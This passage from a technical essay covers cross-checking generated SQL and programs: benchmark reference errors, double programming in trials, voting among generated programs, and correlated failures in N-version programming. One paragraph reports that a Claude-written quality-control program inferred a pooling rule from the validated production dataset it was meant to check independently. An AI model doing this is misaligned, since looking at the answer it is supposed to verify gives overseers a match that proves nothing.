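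They then re-tested 16 systems on the corrected sample. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. On 12 questions, CHESS gained a point from a change to the reference query alone, and in five of these the old reference lacked `DISTINCT` in a count. Another system had left it out on two of the same questions, so its wrong answers had been marked correct. The corrections clearly matter, since some systems moved by nine places, but each of the 100 questions is worth a percentage point, so another sample would produce a different order.

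Zhou and colleagues' detector has four language models write their own query for each question and looks for signs that the reference is wrong, such as results that differ from the models'. It flagged 37.2% of the questions in BIRD's November 2025 version. To turn this into an error rate, the researchers needed to know how often the detector is wrong. On 200 questions that they checked by hand, it flagged 86% of the faulty references and 9% of the correct ones. If *e* is the true share of faulty references, then

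0.372 = 0.86*e* + 0.09(1 − *e*),

which gives *e* ≈ 0.37. The missed errors and the false alarms happen to cancel almost exactly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 43%.

That version of BIRD came after PhD students and engineers had reviewed the benchmark to fix such errors. Zhou and colleagues had found 68 errors in a random sample from the earlier version, and 47 remained after the review. As with the tests in SWE-bench Pro, expert review doesn't guarantee that a reference is right.

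*Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that outside benchmarks, users' questions have no reference query. Anyone who wants to compare results must therefore do a second calculation first.

### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have long paid for one. A trial produces raw records of visits, doses and measurements, and programmers turn these into the datasets and tables that go to regulators. In *double programming*, two people do this separately:

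1. A specification defines every variable, such as which measurement counts as a patient's starting weight.
2. The *production programmer* writes the program whose output the company will submit.
3. A *quality-control programmer* writes another program from the same specification without looking at the first one.
4. A tool such as `PROC COMPARE`, part of the statistics package SAS, lists every value that differs.
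5. The programmers trace each difference to one of the programs or to an unclear sentence in the specification, and correct it.

*Eliminating QC Programming Duplication Through Claude AI-Assisted Independent Code Generation* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that quality control takes 30% to 50% of all programming effort. Independence is also hard to maintain because the second programmer usually sees the production output while looking for differences, and may adjust a correct program to match a wrong one, much as a repair loop does.

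Regulators apparently don't require double programming. According to Yan and Zhang, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for "appropriate controls" on data integrity, and ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, favours matching quality checks to risk. Gamble et al. (2023), in *Determining a risk proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, developed such an approach for British trial units through surveys and two workshops. A unit that works this way might double-program a trial's main result but only read through a simple list of patients.

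### A language model as the second programmer

Yan and Zhang, who work at the drug company Merck but write in a personal capacity, tested whether Claude could be the quality-control programmer. They used public data from an Alzheimer's trial with 254 patients, and the trial's published, validated datasets stood in for the production programmer's output. Claude received the specification and the raw data. Before writing any code, it had to plan each variable, listing the source, the calculation and anything the specification left unclear. A person reviewed the plans, Claude wrote the programs in Python, and a harness compared the results record by record.

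| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Average match | Worst variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| Side effects | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Time to an event | 254 | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Cognitive test scores | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% |

Some variables matched less often than the averages suggest. The worst variable for the cognitive scores, which assigns each record to a visit, matched in 90.9% of records, so it put about 1,130 records in a different visit from the one in the validated data. Yan and Zhang attribute this to unclear rules in the specification, and say that Claude had already flagged the causes of the remaining mismatches in its plans. Their counts contradict that claim for the laboratory results, where Claude flagged nothing as unclear but one variable matched in only 96.2% of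 records.

The work took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review, plus another 10 to 15 minutes to sort out unclear variables. People who know the data estimated that doing it by hand would take three to five working days. That is a large saving, though the manual time is a guess rather than a measurement.

One program also broke the independence the method depends on. The specification said to pool small trial sites but didn't say how small, so the program inferred the rule from the validated dataset. A match on that variable is therefore no evidence that the rule is right. An automatic code review caught the problem, and Yan and Zhang say blocking access to production files would prevent it in real use.

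A quality-control programmer's purpose is to find errors in the production program, but the researchers planted none, so the experiment doesn't show what share Claude would catch. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that a model that writes both programs could make the same misreading in each, but their test couldn't measure this risk because Claude wrote only one of them. The trial's data and specifications are also public, so Claude may have seen them in training.

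### Errors that both calculations inherit

The most obvious source of shared errors is the data. If a fault during import stores one invoice twice, every correct query counts it twice. One question in BIRD is how many posts users created on a certain day, and two tables that should contain the same posts have different numbers of rows. Zhou and colleagues' detector caught 127 of 134 errors caused by wrong SQL but only four of seven caused by inconsistent data, because the models' queries ran on the same flawed data as the reference.

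The specification is another source of shared errors. Some BIRD questions come with a formula that calculates a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in December 2000, this gives 26 in January 2026, when the person is 25. Two programmers who follow the formula will get the same wrong age.

Shared library code has the same effect. Suppose both programmers need the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1, but both call `std` from the Python library NumPy, which divides by *n* by default. For the values 2, 4 and 6, both get about 1.63 instead of 2. If one of them had used the pandas library, which divides by *n* − 1 by default, the results would have differed and exposed the mistake. Using different software for the second calculation is therefore an easy way to make it more independent.

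### Control totals and invariants

A *control total* is a count or sum taken earlier in the process than the calculation it checks. Say the billing system reports sending 1,000 invoices worth $84,200, but the import stores a $200 invoice twice, so both programmers' queries return $84,400. The control total shows that something is wrong, even though the two queries agree. It would miss an import that lost one $200 invoice and duplicated another, because the count and sum would still match.

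Control totals can also catch a common mistake in SQL. To combine invoices with payments, a query *joins* the two tables, which produces one row for each matching pair. Suppose a customer paid a $100 invoice in two instalments and a $50 invoice in one. The joined table has three rows, and adding up the invoice amounts gives

100 + 100 + 50 = $250

instead of $150. The sum of the invoice table before the join exposes this immediately. Adding up only the distinct amounts looks like a fix, because it gives $150 here, but if both invoices were for $100 it would give $100 instead of $200. In *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026), researchers tested nine queries with deliberate mistakes of this kind. Adding a row that should have left the answer unchanged altered the result of eight.

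An *invariant* is a relation that must hold in any correct result, such as regional sales adding up to national sales. The national figure should come from the original invoices. If an analyst calculates both the regional and national figures from the joined table above, the extra $100 is included in both, and the regions still add up to the national total despite the error.

Invariants also can't detect mistakes that preserve the relation they test. Yan and Zhang checked 13 invariants, including that the three treatment groups had 86, 84 and 84 patients and that each change in a cognitive score equalled the current score minus the starting score. All 13 held, despite the mismatches in the table. A program that takes the starting score from the wrong visit can still subtract it correctly, so it would pass the check on score changes.

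These checks are simple arithmetic, so ordinary code should do them. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, describe a tool for trial tables that uses a language model only to interpret differently worded labels, while programmed rules make every numerical decision. They argue that double programming and manual review can miss inconsistencies between tables. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about patient databases. Code first checks denominators, arithmetic, units and plausible ranges, and then a model from a different company reviews the answer. The reviewer can't replace a number, but it can trigger one new query. If that also fails, the system gives no answer.

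A wrong specification is the hardest inherited error to catch this way. The age formula produces plausible whole numbers and consistent totals, and an age one year too high passes any sensible range check. To find the error, someone has to compare a few results with ages calculated from full dates of birth, or read the formula and notice that it ignores birthdays.

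## Generated programs as references for each other

Sometimes an engineer has no old version to check a generated program against, no mature program that does the same job, and no colleague with time to write one. She can still ask a language model for several programs that do the same task and compare them. This takes little time, because a model can write twenty programs before a person has finished reading one. But the programs all come from the same task description, and often from the same model, so they may all be wrong in the same way.

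### Voting, grouping and raising an alarm

Suppose a model writes five invoice programs. The tax rule requires rounding each line to the cent, with halves rounded up, before adding the lines.

| Invoice lines | A | B | C | D | E | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20, $3.40 | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 | $4.60 |
| $1.500, $1.125 | $2.63 | $2.63 | $2.63 | $2.62 | $2.62 | $2.63 |
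| $0.333 three times | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.99 | $0.99 |

*Majority voting* takes the most common output for each invoice. Here it gets the first two right and the third wrong. It suits a system that can keep all five programs running.

A pipeline that has to deliver one program can group the programs by their outputs and pick one from the largest group. That group is A, B and C, so the result is the same as with voting.

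The pipeline can also flag any disagreement for a person to check. On the third invoice, the lone $0.99 would prompt the engineer to reread the tax rule, and she would find that the other four programs had misread it. A vote would reject the $0.99 by four to one. Checking disagreements takes up the engineer's time, however, while voting and grouping don't.

### Picking a program from the larger group

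DiffCodeGen, which He and colleagues described in May 2026, automates the grouping:

1. It asks a model for 18 programs, either by repeating one prompt with some randomness or by rewording the prompt slightly each time.
2. It picks one of the programs and runs a fuzzer on it for a minute to collect inputs.
3. It runs all 18 programs on those inputs. For each pair, it calculates the share of inputs on which the two behave differently.
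4. It merges the most similar programs into groups, and then merges the groups, until two remain.
5. From the larger group, it returns the program with the smallest total difference from the others.

He and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Compared with taking a single program, DiffCodeGen raised the share of problems solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model and set-up. GPT-4o mini gained the most, going from 40.9% to 54.4%. GPT-5 nano, which already solved 88.5%, reached 91.2%. For six of seven models, DiffCodeGen also beat a majority vote based on model-written tests. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved 50.8% with voting and 47.9% with DiffCodeGen.

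The selection requires no further calls to the model, so a full run with GPT-4o mini took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder, a method in which the model also writes the inputs used to choose between programs.

The grouping adds little. With GPT-4.1 nano, a single program solved 47.4% of the problems. Returning the most typical of all 18 programs, without any groups, solved 53.4%, and adding the two groups raised this to 54.4%. That last gain is five problems out of 511, which could easily be chance.

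A large group is also a poor sign that the answer is right. In that experiment, DiffCodeGen failed on about 233 of the 511 problems, but the larger group held fewer than 60% of the programs on only 22 of the 511. So on at least 211 problems, it returned a wrong program from a group that held 60% or more of the programs. Part of the reason is that the method always ends with two groups. If one program crashes on every input and the other 17 disagree among themselves, those 17 still count as the majority.

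On a later set of problems, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini score each program instead of grouping them. This raised the share of problems solved from 46.4% to 50.9% for programs by the weaker GPT-4.1 nano, so the grouping must have passed over some correct programs. It made no difference for the two stronger models. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can choose a wrong program with high confidence if most candidates share a misconception or the task description is ambiguous.

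### Disagreement as a measure of error

In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between a model's programs to estimate how often the model is wrong. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task, *I*, as the probability that two programs it writes for the task give different outputs on a random input. *E* is the probability that a program it writes for the task is wrong on a random input.

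If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The chance of that can't be more than the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If two invoice programs from the same model differ on 6% of invoices on average, the model's programs are wrong on at least 3% on average. The formula gives no upper limit on the error rate, because a model whose programs always add before rounding has an incoherence of zero but is wrong on every invoice where the order changes the total.

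Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models, the newest from mid-2025, on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. For each task they generated ten programs and 1,000 inputs. Among tasks where a model made errors, the programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. On the remaining tasks, roughly a third, the programs all agreed, so comparing them revealed none of the errors.

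More programs helped more than extra inputs did. These are the results for GPT-4o on MBPP:

| Change | Share of faulty tasks where programs disagreed |
|---|---|
| 2 programs | 40% |
| 10 programs | 72% |
| 50 programs | 81% |
| 100 inputs instead of 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000 | 74% |

Raising the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from 0.2 to 1.0 also increased the share from 54% to 81%. But even with 50 programs, about a fifth of the faulty tasks produced no disagreement.

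Valentin and colleagues say their method never raises a false alarm. That is true in a narrow sense, provided that each input has only one correct output. A disagreement between programs then proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but not that any particular program is wrong. If nine of ten programs are right, the method still flags the task, although a developer who picked one at random would have a 90% chance of getting a correct program.

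Their most useful figures for a cross-check come from the tasks where the programs agreed. The average error on those tasks was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions, which can lead every program to a sensible reading that differs from the reference solution. A developer who relied on agreement alone would have the same problem, because the programs could agree on a reading she didn't intend.

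### When the majority has the bug

Voting is particularly risky if the programs are all based on one that already has a bug. In *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for bugs in programs that have passed all their existing tests. Their tool, AID, repeatedly prompts a language model with the program and its specification to get several repaired versions, then drops any that fail the existing tests. The model also writes a program that generates the test inputs.

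They give the example of a program that should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. The faulty version only checks whether they add up to 17. Suppose the model writes four variants, and three keep this check while one compares the sorted numbers. For the input 5, 6, 6, the original and three variants output yes and one variant correctly outputs no, so a majority vote would accept the wrong answer by four to one.

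AID ignores the variants that agree with the original. If any variant gives a different output, AID reports a bug and takes that output as correct, or the most common one if there are several. The reasoning is that a model that has just read a faulty program is more likely to copy the old mistake than to introduce a new one.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule separately from the rest of AID, on 251 faulty C++ programs written by people. With ten variants, replacing the majority vote with this rule raised the share of bugs found from 16% to 22% and the share of correct reports from 48% to 59%. The complete tool found 29% of the bugs, and 70% of its reports were correct.

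However, every program in these tests had a bug. If the original is correct, any variant that behaves differently causes a false alarm, and nobody measured how often that happens. On code that is mostly right, far fewer than 70% of the reports might be real bugs. The experiment used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022 and 2023 that writes much worse code than current ones, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the argument against voting applies whenever the variants come from a common source.

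### How much agreement proves

How much to trust two programs that agree depends on how often they fail on the same input. Suppose each input has one right answer, each program is wrong on an input with probability *p*, and both are wrong with probability *q*. Let *s* be the probability that they give the same wrong output when both are wrong.

The chance that at least one program is wrong is 2*p* − *q*, because adding the two chances counts the joint failures twice. Both programs are therefore right with probability 1 − 2*p* + *q*, and they then agree. They also agree, wrongly, with probability *qs*. So if they agree, the answer is right with probability

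(1 − 2*p* + *q*) / (1 − 2*p* + *q* + *qs*).

The check misses any error that both programs make, which is a fraction *qs*/*p* of one program's errors. The table compares two pairs of programs, with each program wrong on 10% of inputs.

| | Independent failures | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong (*q*) | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Same output when both are wrong (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The programs agree | 81.1% | 90.8% |
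| The answer is right, if they agree | 99.9% | 94.7% |
| One program's errors that the check misses | 1% | 48% |

If the programs fail independently, *q* is 0.1 × 0.1. Agreement then makes the answer almost certain to be correct, and the check catches 99% of errors, compared with barely half when the failures are related. Programs with related failures also agree more often, so an engineer who judged programs by how rarely they differed would prefer the pair whose agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer.

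The 94.7% is less reassuring than it seems, because a single program is already right 90% of the time. The check cuts the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to 5.3%.

Better models don't necessarily make the check stronger. Suppose a new model avoids the mistakes that only one of the two programs made, but still makes the shared ones. Then *p* falls to 0.06 and *q* stays at 0.06. The code has improved, but the check now misses 80% of the remaining errors.

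An engineer can't calculate *q* or *s* from the programs' outputs alone, because she can't tell agreement on a right answer from agreement on a wrong one. She needs inputs with known answers, and enough of them that the programs fail together on some.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1978, Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a vote decides the output. If the versions fail independently and rarely, the chance that most of them fail on the same input falls rapidly as more versions are added.

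In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether this holds. As Ron and colleagues recount, 27 students at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a Pascal version of the missile-interceptor program from the angle example, which has a long list of geometric conditions. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. A later study of the faults traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

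Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how this can happen without any copying. Some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability *p*, the mean of *θ*. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so

*q* = mean of *θ*² = *p*² + variance of *θ*.

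The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise *q* is larger than *p*², even if the programmers never meet.

A modest difference in difficulty between inputs is enough to produce the related failures in the table above. Suppose one input in six is hard, and programs fail on 60% of the hard inputs and none of the others. Then *p* = 0.6/6 = 0.1 and *q* = 0.36/6 = 0.06, even if two separate teams write the programs.

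Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the programs fail together less often, possibly even less often than if their failures were independent. For generated code, the question is whether using a different AI model or programming language changes which inputs are hard.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

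Ron and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification and paired each of 23 models with Python, Rust and Pascal to get 69 versions. Of these, 48 passed the 200 random tests. For most of the others, the agent produced no program or one that crashed.

The models were from 2025 and early 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, several versions of GPT-5 from 5.2 to 5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3, and smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families. More capable models have since come out, so the failure rates are probably out of date, and the way the failures overlap is the more interesting result.

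On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent didn't prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing versions in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions used the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three.

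For a triangle whose angles are all less than 90°, these are the same circle. For a flat triangle, they can be very different. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0) contains the points (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 10, the points fit, but the faulty versions reject them.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the faults to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the condition on angles, which the specification allows to be read in two ways. It is less convincing here, because whether three points fit inside a circle is a clear question and the agents used the wrong formula to answer it. A specification that mentioned flat triangles, for instance, might have prevented the error, but its author would have had to think of the problem first.

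### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and let each group vote. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They conclude that voting is useful even though the failures aren't independent.

The averages hide what the vote did. The following breakdown is an inference from the published totals, not a count that Ron and colleagues report. Suppose that 18 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three gets those inputs wrong if it contains at least two of the 18. With 30 other versions to choose from, the number of such groups is

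153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406,

where 153 is the number of pairs among the 18 and 816 the number of triples. If each of these groups fails 419 times and no other group fails, the mean is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131.

The fit is even closer after accounting for the other 10 of the 429 joint failures. If one more pair of versions both fail on those 10 inputs, another 46 groups fail 10 times each. The mean becomes 130.99 and the number of groups without failures becomes 11,844, both exactly as published. The worst group in the data also fails 419 times, as this explanation predicts.

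The failures can then be divided by kind:

| Kind of failure | Mean for one version | Mean for a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Inputs on which only one version fails | 230 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed every isolated failure but left most of the shared fault. One very poor version produced 218 of the 387 isolated failures, so a team could have got much of the benefit by finding and discarding that version.

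Including that version also understates the overlap. Because it fails so often, chance alone should produce many joint failures between it and the others, and these make up most of the 115 expected. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

Voting reduced the shared fault slightly, from 157 to 131, because fewer than half of the versions had it. With 18 faulty versions out of 48, or 37.5%, faulty versions are the majority in 31% of groups. If 60% of the versions had shared the fault, they would have been the majority in about 65% of groups, and voting would have made the results worse. Larger groups strengthen this effect in both directions. A vote among all 48 versions would have been right on every input, by at least 30 to 18, but if 30 versions had shared the fault, the vote would have been wrong on every input it affected.

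By these figures, raising an alarm at any disagreement works much better than voting. All three versions share the fault in only 816 groups, or 4.7%. In the other groups where the wrong answer would win the vote, one version is right, so a harness that reported every disagreement would have exposed the fault. The harness would still have needed to try one of the 419 inputs, and somebody would have had to work out that the lone version was right.

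The choice of agent also mattered. None of the 11 accepted versions written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so using any one of them would have been better than a vote among three random versions. But an engineer without a trusted reference wouldn't know this in advance, and 11 versions of one program are too few to show that Codex is generally safer.

### Different models, languages and prompts

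One specification from the 1980s is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems with twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They left out the largest models, partly because of cost. The strongest they tested were GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 mini, and some of the others date from 2024.

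They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and let groups of the remaining programs vote. To see how much shared failures cost, they calculated

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected with independent failures − the same average).

A value of 1 would mean that voting helped as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and a value of 0 would mean that it didn't help. The value was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Average reliability rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

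The 0.88 is hard to square with the paper's other counts, which imply that only 68% of the remaining programs passed every test. Averaging by problem instead of by program may explain part of the gap. The comparisons between kinds of group are more informative than the absolute level:

| What the three programs have in common | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
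| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model clearly helps most. Asking the same model to think step by step, or to be unconventional, barely changes which inputs its programs get wrong. This counts against using reworded prompts to get independent programs, as DiffCodeGen and metamorphic prompt testing do, though rewording may still help in other ways.

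Some pairs of models are much better than others. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, reached 0.59 in groups of three. But a group whose failures are nearly independent can still be less reliable than its best member. The most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the best single model before paying for several.

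Their definition of independence assumes that every test is equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, differences in difficulty would produce some of the overlap even without any similarity between the models. Nogueira and colleagues partly allow for this by analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases separately. The overlap was stronger on edge cases, where 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. For someone who relies on the check, a joint failure does the same damage whether it comes from a hard input or from similar training.

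A comparison can still detect a joint failure if the two programs' outputs differ. Both this study and the one by Ron and colleagues count a joint failure whenever two programs are wrong on the same input, whether or not their outputs match, so they measure *q* but not *s*. In the circle problem, *s* is probably close to 1, because the conditions have yes-or-no answers and the programs use the same wrong formula.

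In other cases *s* may be much lower. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most had the same underlying fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. So programs with the same misconception can disagree, and a cross-check would then catch them. For another problem, 254 programs were too slow because they repeated a calculation that a direct formula could replace. They all failed on the same large inputs, but a harness with a time limit would detect that without comparing programs.

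### A few known answers

When generated programs are checked against each other, a few trusted examples can keep shared mistakes from passing as correct. Silva and Perera (2026) point out in *BACE* that choosing the largest group of agreeing programs fails whenever a wrong group is larger than the correct one. Their system, BACE, generates many programs and tests and treats both as possibly wrong. It always treats the one to three worked examples that come with each problem as correct.

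BACE gives each program a probability of being correct, starting at 20%, and updates it after every test. A program that fails a worked example drops to zero. One that passes becomes more credible, depending on how often a wrong program would pass by luck. If that chance is 20%, each pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5:

| Worked examples passed | Odds of being correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|
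| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 5 to 4 | 56% |
| 2 | 25 to 4 | 86% |
| 3 | 125 to 4 | 97% |

The system then raises a generated test's credibility if probably correct programs pass it and lowers it if mostly doubtful ones do. With three models, BACE solved 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points more LiveCodeBench problems than CodeSIM, a rival system that doesn't generate tests. The two systems differ in many ways, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much the worked examples contributed.

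The 97% in the table holds only if the examples are also independent of each other. A wrong program that passes one easy example will usually pass the next easy one too. Three invoices in whole cents would raise all five invoice programs to 97%, even though none of them is correct.

The engineer should therefore choose examples that test different parts of the rule. The invoice with three lines of $0.333 and a known total of $0.99 eliminates A, B, C and D, which had won the vote, and leaves only E. But E wrongly rounds $1.125 down to $1.12, so the engineer needs a second example, with a half cent in it, to find that error and see that the model needs to write a sixth program.
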